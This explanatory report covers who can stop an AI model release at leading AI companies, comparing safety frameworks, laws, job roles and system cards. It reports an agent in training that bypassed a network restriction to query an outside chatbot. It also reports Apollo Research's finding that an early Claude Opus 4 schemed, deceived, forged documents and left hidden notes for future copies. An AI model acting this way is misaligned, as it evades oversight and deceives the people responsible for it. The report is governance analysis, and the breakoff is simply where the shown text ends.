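# Who can block a model release at AI companies: quality assurance, trust and safety, and research safety staff

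## Release decisions and the staff who test models

A release decision is a company's choice to make an AI model, or an update to one, available to its own staff, selected customers or everyone. Several groups of staff test the model first. One checks whether it works well and behaves as the company intended, another looks for ways people could misuse it or be harmed by it, and a third studies whether it has dangerous abilities or pursues aims its developers did not intend.

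A tester who finds a problem a week before launch may be able to stop the launch, or may only be able to report the problem to someone who can. This depends on the company, the kind of problem and how far along the release is.

### The stages of a release

A model reaches the public in steps, starting as a training checkpoint, a saved copy of a model that is still in training. At this point a company can halt the training run, a single experiment or the model's output. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, use by staff and release to outsiders as separate stages. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI also built a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an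 order, even if the researcher who wrote the program did not give it a stop function.

OpenAI has paused training, which can delay any release that depends on the paused run even if nobody refuses the launch. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in training got round a network restriction and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before the company stopped it. OpenAI then kept training and evaluation of its most capable models on hold until 1 October. In August, it had already suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on a model it planned to release. It also held back its largest planned run, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* noted that the company had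 not said when that run would resume. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced), which would make continuing to train a separate decision.

The next step is use by the company's own staff. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defined internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it, and reported that governance of this step for highly advanced systems "appears absent". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that outsiders still know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about external releases. OpenAI described part of its process in its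 November text. Before staff can use a model outside its isolated research environment, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it. The stakes are higher outside that environment because the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. A company can refuse to let staff use a model, or withdraw it from them later, without any customer noticing.

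A company may give selected outsiders access to a model before releasing it to the public. OpenAI reserves some of its stronger cyber defence and life sciences abilities for vetted specialists. A company can keep a model in limited access for as long as it likes, so a concern too weak to prevent all outside access may still keep the model from most users.

An A/B test gives some users the new version of a model and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of what went wrong with a faulty ChatGPT update and why, describes how the company used these trials. It ran them on a small number of users after its safety checks, and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The company can still end the trial and cancel the wider launch, but by then some users already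 have the model, and people who favour releasing it have user data to set against a tester's doubts.

For general release OpenAI adds more safety tests, and for its most capable models it brings in outside testers. It also publishes a system card, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards. A company can stop a launch even on the day itself. *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards*, a job posting from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes someone who runs the safeguards side of a launch-day "war room", prepares the procedures for undoing a launch and is responsible for "driving go/no-go calls on deployment decisions". The same person briefs executives on whether the launch is ready, which suggests that someone more senior may make the final decision.

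Updates to a released model also need release decisions. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in about a year. Once an update is out, the company can stop it only by reversing it. When OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update, it first changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), then took about 24 hours to restore the earlier version. By then, users had had the faulty version for several days.

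### Who tests the models

In most of the software industry, quality assurance (QA) staff test whether a product works as intended. The leading AI companies hardly use that title for people who test models. OpenAI's careers page listed 803 open jobs, none with "QA" in the title. The word "quality" appeared only in hardware and data-centre jobs, such as *Quality Engineer, Rack Infrastructure & Site Operations*, which involves checking data-centre equipment.

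AI companies do quality assurance under other names. Evaluation engineers build the tests that measure a model's skill at mathematics, coding or conversation. Anthropic advertised for a programme manager to coordinate such tests from early development to launch, and described them as a way to measure whether its models "meet the bar". OpenAI also has experienced model designers try each new model before launch, in sessions that staff call "vibe checks". The designers look for problems that may not show up in a score, such as an odd tone or a reply that feels disrespectful.

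Much of this work seems to happen close to product development. Anthropic put its Model Quality engineering team in the group that makes Claude Code, its coding tool, and asked the team to close the gaps it finds as well as measure them. A traditional QA department hands the defects it finds to others to fix. Engineers who both measure and fix problems can fix them quickly, but their objections presumably go first to managers who also want the product released on time.

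Trust and safety staff write and enforce rules on misuse and on harm to users, including minors. OpenAI has a department with that name. Anthropic calls its own "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)", and its *Software Engineer, Safeguards* describes the team's work as monitoring models, preventing misuse and ensuring user well-being. Before a launch, these staff check whether the model helps with forbidden requests or answers badly when a user is in distress. They also tune classifiers, which are programs that flag or block dangerous exchanges. Making a classifier stricter stops more abuse but turns away more ordinary customers, so these staff also make commercial trade-offs. Some related work falls under other departments. OpenAI listed its engineer for youth well-being under product engineering, and the managers who set policy for model behaviour under a separate department called Model Policy.

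Research safety staff test for dangerous capabilities and for misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that a model's developers did not intend. Their work begins before a launch and continues after it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits that test whether a model's good behaviour holds up under pressure. Most of these researchers at OpenAI work in the Safety Systems and Alignment departments. Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)* describes the Frontier Red Team, which studies what the most advanced models can do, as a technical research team within the company's Policy organisation. This gives the team some distance from the managers of any one product, but may also leave it further from daily decisions about a launch.

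The table gives example job titles from the two companies' vacancies, with the department in brackets where the company named one. Two of the titles come from Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Safety Evaluations* and *Join our team*.

| Staff | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality assurance | Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments (Agents) | Model Quality Software Engineer, Claude Code |
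| Trust and safety | Safety Response Operations Lead (Trust & Safety) | Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Safety Evaluations |
| Research safety | Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks (Safety Systems) | Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Policy) |

These groups overlap. Anthropic's enforcement analyst, for example, works in trust and safety but tests models, which an outsider might expect QA or research staff to do.

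### Five kinds of power over a launch

A tester with a veto can stop a release, and the person in charge of the product cannot override the decision. For example, a company would create a veto if it required its head of child safety to approve each launch and let nobody else give that approval.

A test or concern that stops a release until someone resolves it is called launch-blocking. A company can make a test launch-blocking by agreeing in advance that a model that fails it will not launch. OpenAI's post-mortem described "blocking evaluations" of this kind, mostly for harm that a malicious user could do with the model. OpenAI also tested for deception and for hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods as fact, but used those tests more to track progress than to block launches.

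Formally, the power to advise is weaker than the power to block a release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains the company's safety framework, its published policy on severe risks and the safeguards they require. Under this policy, an internal group of safety leaders recommends whether to deploy a model, and the company's leadership decides. Staff can also escalate a disagreement, which means taking it to someone more senior. For example, any OpenAI employee can propose that the company disclose a safety incident, and if colleagues disagree, the same group of safety leaders decides.

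Staff are then left with informal persuasion. Before the April 2025 update, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, so those testers could offer only their own judgement.

Formal authority is the right to decide, as written in a policy, contract or law. Real authority, a term from economics, is effective control over the decision, whoever holds the formal right. Advisers with no formal say have something close to a veto if the leadership always follows their recommendations, while someone who holds a written veto but is afraid to use it has very little real authority.

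### Grounds for stopping a release

Poor performance is the most obvious reason to hold a model back. If a new version writes worse code than the old one, product managers are likely to agree with the testers that it should not ship. Bad behaviour, such as flattery, deception and made-up facts, is harder to measure. Until its post-mortem in May 2025, OpenAI did not formally treat it as a reason to block a launch. The company then promised to do so, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the user data looked good.

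Harm to users is a separate reason to block a release because a model can be pleasant and accurate on average and still harm a person who asks about suicide or an illness. OpenAI tests its models on such questions before launch.

Some models raise concern because they are too good at something dangerous, so companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger required safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The finding required OpenAI to put stronger safeguards in place but did not rule out a release. Ziosi and colleagues observed that some companies treat a threshold as a tripwire that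 leads to "do not release" or "stop development", while others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, attach a set of protections to each level. Under the second approach, a tester who proves that a model is dangerous may change the terms and date of the launch without stopping it.

A company might stop a release over misalignment if the model bypassed security limits to finish a task. OpenAI tests for that behaviour before it lets staff use a model outside the research environment. A company may also stop a release over legal exposure, the risk that the release would break a law or bring a lawsuit. OpenAI wrote a separate governance framework for specific regulatory duties, including those under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Ziosi and colleagues point out that European rules also require companies to give their reasons for going ahead with a deployment. A tester's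 unresolved warning could therefore cause legal difficulties for the company.

### Why no single source settles the question

A written policy establishes who has formal authority, but it doesn't show what happened when staff disagreed shortly before a launch. Job postings describe duties and departments but show very little about whose objections win. Companies choose which failures to explain in a post-mortem, and a launch that someone quietly stopped may leave no public record.

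Outside inspection has not filled the gap. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four safety and research organisations would work as "embedded assessors" of its safety practices. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. One of them, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. Von Arx added that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack. A tester who objected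 in the last week before a launch might well have done so there.

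## Who may block a release under companies' written policies

AI companies set out who has the authority to stop a launch mainly in their safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists features these frameworks share, including conditions for halting development and plans for internal and external oversight. The details differ, but at most companies testers supply evidence and executives decide what to do with it.

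### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It concerns only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The policy applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It applies to a small update only if the update could plausibly take a model over a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI's safety leaders, decides whether the policy applies.

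Suppose testers suspect that a new model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. They first run automated tests. OpenAI has chosen in advance which scores suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a closer study, such as laboratory work or testing by outside experts.

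If the model has crossed the threshold, staff also prepare a Safeguards Report. It describes the ways the harm could happen, the protections against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so the group is supposed to look for a way to launch safely before it advises against launching.

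The recommendation goes to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, who makes the go/no-go decision and can accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group. OpenAI said the group cannot "filibuster", meaning it can't delay a launch by prolonging its review.

Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decision when the group needs one. Nothing in the framework prevents leadership from replacing a member at the end of the year for often advising against launches.

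OpenAI has committed in writing not to deploy a model at the "High" capability level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, so an executive who rejected the group's advice would need to argue that the safeguards were good enough. Any employee can partly check that argument by asking for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits on very sensitive information. Employees can also report a suspected breach of the policy. These rights make it harder to overrule the group quietly, but they don't let an employee stop the launch.

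OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. A tester's objection that would have blocked a launch before the change could therefore carry less weight afterward, even though the model is the same.

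The 2025 text has a stricter rule for "Critical" models, those that could cause a new kind of severe harm. OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. The rule first applied to Astra. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have reached this level in cybersecurity. It kept many research jobs paused until they met new security requirements, but some Astra training and testing already met them and could continue. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model within days.

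The *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's policy for its legal duties in California and the European Union, followed in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer policy has a lower threshold for harm of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, and loss of control over a model. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to record why it considers the risk acceptable and what might later invalidate that judgement.

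The newer policy refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on deployment. Research safety staff therefore have more grounds to object, but no more power over the outcome. Only senior people can propose changes to the policy: the Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership and five named officials, including the head of safety systems and the general counsel.

### The board's power to stop a launch

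OpenAI's board can overrule the chief executive, but accounts differ somewhat on how much power its Safety and Security Committee has. In September 2024 Jay Peters of The Verge reported that OpenAI was making the committee an independent oversight body. OpenAI wrote then that the committee, along with the full board, would oversee launches and have "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". Under the 2025 framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports from the leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Сизов (2026) went further in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, reporting that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models such as Astra.

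These accounts are compatible if "final say" means that the board side can refuse a release after the chief executive has agreed to it. But the framework does not require the committee's approval for launch, so the chief executive's decision stands if the committee does nothing. If its approval were required, the committee could stop a release by waiting for better evidence. Because it only has a right to step in, it has to notice the problem, form a view and act before the launch date.

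The committee also depends heavily on what the company tells it. Under the 2024 arrangement, company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee can demand more, but it would need to know what to ask for. If the briefing left out a tester's doubts, the tester would have to reach the directors some other way.

The committee gained a technical expert in September 2026, when Paul Christiano, who helped develop a central method for training language models, joined the board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) described the committee's role as overseeing risk management, offered to contribute expertise, and said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. An expert director may spot a weak argument in a briefing that other directors would accept, and this could matter more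 in practice than adding another clause to the policy.

OpenAI Ireland Limited is the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU, and its own directors oversee systemic risk there. The Frontier Governance Framework does not state whether they could block an EU release over the parent company's objections.

The reviews between stages that OpenAI described in November 2026 fit into the same structure. 日本時事新聞 reported that the Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions made at each stage, and that the board committee supervises. OpenAI may halt training or forgo a release if the evidence falls short of its standard. The safety review is compulsory, but the group's check is optional, which makes it weaker than one every model must pass. The news report does not identify an official whose refusal would be final.

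### Stronger powers over training

OpenAI has proposed much stronger powers for staff over training than over release. Its September 2026 guidelines called for several senior managers to review the safety case for a training run, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is safe enough. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reported that, under the proposal, each of these managers should be able to veto the run. The reviewers would include the head of research or a vice-president, the safety lead and the chief scientist.

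A safety lead with that right would hold a real veto, since the head of research could not simply outvote them. OpenAI also wants the managers in charge of a run to be accountable for its safety case and any incidents, including in their performance reviews. OpenAI was already putting the proposals into practice when it published them, though it expected to adjust them.

Less senior staff can halt some work too. Since August, OpenAI's monitoring software has alerted the safety, security and research teams when a model seems to have broken a critical security boundary. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under the September guidelines, a run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

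Doubt is enough to stop a training run, but before a release, doubts go into a report and the chief executive weighs them against the reasons for launching. Part of the reason may be that a paused run can resume after a few hours without customers knowing, whereas cancelling a launch disrupts marketing plans and contracts.

According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company let some employees use a model trained for long tasks, then paused their access after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed. It restored limited access after adding new tests and closer monitoring. The episode shows that a pause can work even after a model has passed its formal tests. However, this pause came before any public launch, when fewer people had a reason to argue against it.

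### Other companies

Anthropic has given more formal power to a safety official, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, this officer approves the relevant training and deployment decisions based on reports about a model's abilities and safeguards. The chief executive and the officer together judge whether the safeguards are adequate. If they decide to go ahead, they must share the decision and the reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the launch. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of the company's directors.

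Version 2.2 has no procedure for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. Read literally, it would let the officer stop a launch by withholding approval, which is about the closest any of these policies comes to a veto. The officer isn't necessarily independent of the company's research. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer.

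The strength of the officer's approval also depends on the rules behind it. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a third version of the policy, which dropped its promise to pause unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The officer can no longer point to that fixed commitment and has to rely more on judgement. TensorFeed, an AI news site, reports that this policy remains voluntary and that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with Californian law.

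Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached a critical capability level can go on general release only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. The company named three councils that might review its response to such a model, including its AGI Safety Council (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth of ability). If one of these councils must approve a launch, it can block the launch by withholding approval. But the framework did not specify which council would act, and it gave no stated right for a single member to block a release.

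At Microsoft, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, receive the test results with a recommendation and make the final decision. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a leadership team can ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the release. Meta also said it would not release a "high" risk model, and would stop developing a "critical" one, until it had reduced the risk. At Amazon, evaluators report a model that crosses a threshold to the senior vice-president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel.

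xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put numbers on some of its conditions in August 2025. It aimed to deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 requests for forbidden dangerous help and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a particular honesty test. A fixed score can help a tester, because nobody needs to argue about whether the result is bad enough. The honesty limit was so loose, however, that a model could lie in nearly half the cases and still pass. xAI planned to appoint a "risk owner" for each main danger but did not state whether that person could refuse a launch.

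The table gives the arrangements under the dated versions described above.

| Company and version | Who tests | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule | Main grounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | Internal evaluators, sometimes outside experts | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board, with its safety committee reviewing | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement, loss of control |
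| Anthropic, May 2025 | Internal evaluators | Internal safety teams, sometimes outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No stated right; board and trust learn of the decision before launch | Weapons of mass destruction, automated AI research |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Internal evaluators | Authors of the safety case | A corporate governance body | Not stated | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, deceptive behaviour |
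| Microsoft, February 2025 | Internal evaluators | Staff who prepare the deployment recommendation | Executives responsible for AI governance or delegates | Not stated | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several fields | A leadership team | Not stated | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks |
| xAI, August 2025 | Internal evaluators | Planned risk owners | Not stated | Not stated | Help with weapons and cyberattacks, loss of control, dishonesty |
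| Amazon, February 2025 | Internal evaluators | Evaluators, through reports to three senior officials | Senior leadership | Not stated | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research |

"Not stated" means that a tester could not point to a published procedure for taking a lost argument to the board. Someone may still have the power, since a board can normally overrule executives under company law, whatever a safety policy contains.

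QA and trust and safety staff are almost absent from these policies. Neither of OpenAI's two policies gives a QA team or a trust and safety department any part in a launch decision. Both policies do rely on trust and safety work as a safeguard, through monitoring users and investigating misuse. These staff can affect a launch if their monitoring is too weak to support the Safeguards Report. But if they think a model gives poor answers to distressed teenagers, the Preparedness Framework usually won't cover the problem, because the harm is well below the level of thousands of deaths. The same is true if a QA tester finds that a model flatters its users. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework in 2025 and handles it through its rules for model behaviour and product use.

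### How the frameworks compare with other industries

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study from the French non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four areas: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them, and governs the whole process.

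The median score was 18% overall and 20% on governance, which includes decision-making and internal challenge. A framework that combined the best existing practice on each governance criterion would have scored 75%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting practices that a competitor has already written down. At least half the companies scored 0% on the criterion for an executive risk officer.

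In banking, a chief risk officer typically ranks alongside the executives who run the business and can challenge their decisions. A safety lead who reports to the head of research is in a weaker position. However, a framework's score reflects only the company's written policies, so a company with an influential safety lead could score zero, while one could score well by appointing a chief risk officer whom the chief executive ignores. The benchmark is also demanding, because aviation and nuclear regulators developed their rules over decades and most AI frameworks date from after the 2024 Seoul summit.

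### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risks, how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally, and how its internal governance ensures that staff carry out these processes. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

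The law also protects some of the people who might object to a launch. It bars developers from punishing employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report, on reasonable grounds, that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and pass reports to officers and directors at least quarterly.

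This protection is more useful for a persistent danger than for a dispute days before a launch, because a quarterly report may reach the directors long after the model is released. It also covers only part of the testing staff. A QA tester worried about flattery, or a child-safety specialist worried about harm to individual users, would have trouble showing a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

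The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a company assigns responsibility for overseeing severe risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and independently checking that it is effective. The company must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

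The code also promotes what it calls a healthy risk culture, in which staff can challenge decisions about risk and have incentives to do so. Companies that sign it agree not to retaliate against workers who report concerns to the authorities, and to tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year. The companies must also judge whether a model's risks are acceptable before going ahead with it. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only this chapter.

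Neither SB 53 nor the code gives any employee, including the head of safety, a veto over model releases, but both leave companies free to create one. In Europe, the European Commission has the strongest outside power. Under the AI Act, it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

### A test for the power to say no

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose a way to distinguish between real power to stop a system and a general promise of oversight. They define control as the effective capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and step in while this can still change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to act. Their first question is who inside an organisation can stop a system's training or deployment, rather than only recommend a stop or ask for a delay.

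An adequate answer to the question of who can block a release identifies the person who owns the decision, "Not a committee, function, or title", and gives the date the arrangement took effect. It includes a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions staff challenged or how many launches the company stopped. It also includes either a description of a stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation, or an admission that neither has happened.

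OpenAI meets part of this test. The decision belongs to the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he can delegate it, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish the delegate's name. The arrangement dates from 15 April 2025. OpenAI has published figures for how quickly it can halt a model in research, but its framework doesn't count how often the Safety Advisory Group advised against a launch or how often leadership rejected its advice. OpenAI's pauses in training, its suspension of staff access in July and, according to press reports, its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra are evidence that work can stop, but they don't establish that a tester or adviser could have forced a stop against the chief executive's wishes.

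Anthropic's version 2.2 does better at identifying who decides. It assigns the decision to two officials whom the public can identify, though their joint responsibility makes it less clear which of them would answer for a mistake. The policy is dated. It does no better on disclosure, because it does not require Anthropic to publish how many launches the officer questioned, changed or refused. A reader therefore can't learn from the policy whether an officer has ever used the power it creates to withhold approval.

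Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative measure is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone needed to stop a launch. This measure avoids rewarding a company for blocking as many launches as possible. When a launch goes badly, they want a public review to judge the decision rather than its outcome, because a surgeon judged by death rate can keep the rate low by refusing sick patients. They also want companies to record each challenge before the decision is made and to reveal the challenger's name only to an outside supervisor, so that junior staff can object without being punished for it. The public record would name anyone who overrode a warning.

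A company could pass this test without giving its testers any more power to block a release. It could name its chief executive, give a date, report that staff had challenged no decisions, and admit that it had never tested a stop. That would be a more honest answer than most companies now give, but the paper's separate demand for protection for people who challenge decisions does more to help testers.

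### The case for leaving the decision with executives

Companies have good reasons to give the chief executive the final decision. A launch involves security, law, customers and competition as well as the risks that testers report, and a specialist in one of these may not see the others. A single decision-maker is also easier to hold responsible. If six people each have a veto, nobody may feel responsible for the launches that go ahead, since each can assume someone else would have objected.

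A veto can also affect whom a company hires, because executives have a reason to appoint an agreeable head of safety if that person can block their product. A cautious expert who can only advise might find more problems than a veto-holder chosen for being easy to work with. This argument is weaker if the board makes the appointment, but OpenAI's leadership appoints its Safety Advisory Group even though the group has no veto.

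Some critics of central safety teams say such a team can become a place where colleagues file warnings without acting on them. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* made this point when OpenAI broke up that group. Product managers may take more care if they can't assume that a safety department will catch their mistakes.

These arguments support making executives responsible for launching a model, but they are less convincing as reasons to let the same executives dismiss a serious warning on their own. The chief executive has more to gain from a successful launch than the testers do, and may therefore underestimate a risk. A company can keep one person in charge of approvals and still let a safety officer delay a launch until the board has heard both sides. The delay would have drawbacks, especially if the officer was wrong, but people who answer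 for the whole company would still make the final decision. OpenAI's own proposal for training goes further and would give the safety lead a full veto.

### How far the written rules reach

A policy can name the right people and still fail if the company rearranges their jobs. OpenAI's May 2026 policy lists its head of preparedness among those who can propose changes, and by September the company had split up its catastrophic-risk team. The new arrangement might work as well or better, but readers can't tell from the policy's titles whether the same people still see the test results in time.

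The written rules also do not cover what happens before an objection becomes formal. A manager can ask a tester to soften a report or narrow the question it answers, and an experienced tester may drop a concern after seeing earlier ones go nowhere. The Safety Advisory Group would then receive a report that raises no objection and recommend the launch without anyone having overruled the group. Conversely, executives may drop a feature because they expect the safety team to object.

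Even a formal review may not work as described, as disputes over the joint review board of Microsoft and OpenAI illustrate. Christiano, who now sits on the committee that oversees OpenAI's launches, urged people to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". For a release decision, that would mean publishing the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and what the chief executive did with it. Under its framework, OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where necessary, but it does not commit to publishing the group's recommendation. Employees can see only a summary of the recommendation, and only on request.

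## What system cards and risk reports show about sign-off

OpenAI doesn't promise to publish its advisers' recommendations, but AI companies do give some account of each release in a system card. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it assesses how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. The reports cover its most capable models up to a certain date, including some that only its staff can use. Both kinds of document consist mostly of test results and descriptions of safeguards, with little about who approved a launch.

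### Who approved the release

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions sign-off in a passage about safeguards. An internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and leadership's decision that the protections were good enough for a public launch. This most likely means the group supported the launch, but the passage doesn't include names, a vote or any conditions the group may have set.

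Anthropic described more of its procedure in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Its Frontier Red Team tested the model for dangerous abilities and wrote a report, and a separate Alignment Stress Testing team wrote a critique of it. Both documents went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who chose the level of safeguards. The Alignment Stress Testing team had no veto, but its critique reached them without going through the Frontier Red Team.

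Anthropic has also named some of its internal critics. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe. Anthropic published a review of the report by two of its own staff, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, alongside one from METR. But the report concerned models that customers were already using, so neither review was a condition of launch.

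Google DeepMind's 2025 documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro describe evaluators who work outside the development team and supply evidence for the release decision. The evaluators give the developers only general findings and keep the test questions secret, so the team can't train the model to pass. This makes the results more trustworthy but doesn't give the evaluators a say in the launch.

### How a finding can change a launch

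A finding blocks a release if it keeps the company from giving that version of the model to its intended users. More often, the company releases the model with added safeguards, such as filters or restricted access to some abilities. It may also publish the finding and release the model unchanged. The line between blocking a release and adding safeguards is unclear, because safeguards can take weeks to build and the launch may have to wait for them.

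### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 in situations where deceiving people would help it reach a goal. The model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version to the public or to its own staff. In some tests the model tried to write self-spreading programs, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself, although Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

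Anthropic did not release that version. Its own staff had seen similar behaviour and blamed much of it on the model's willingness to follow harmful instructions, which they reduced with further training. The company released a later version in May 2025 and included Apollo's advice in the system card. It also added stricter protections against weapons misuse because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant capability threshold.

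This is a rare published case of an outside tester advising against a deployment, but it is weak evidence that the advice changed anything, because Anthropic already knew about the problem and companies routinely keep training early versions before launch. Apollo's published assessment covers only the early version, so Anthropic itself judged whether the fix had worked. If Apollo had held a veto, Anthropic would have needed Apollo to test the final model and agree to its release.

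### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. These organisations used it to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI (2026) partly supported Anthropic's claim in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, finding a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

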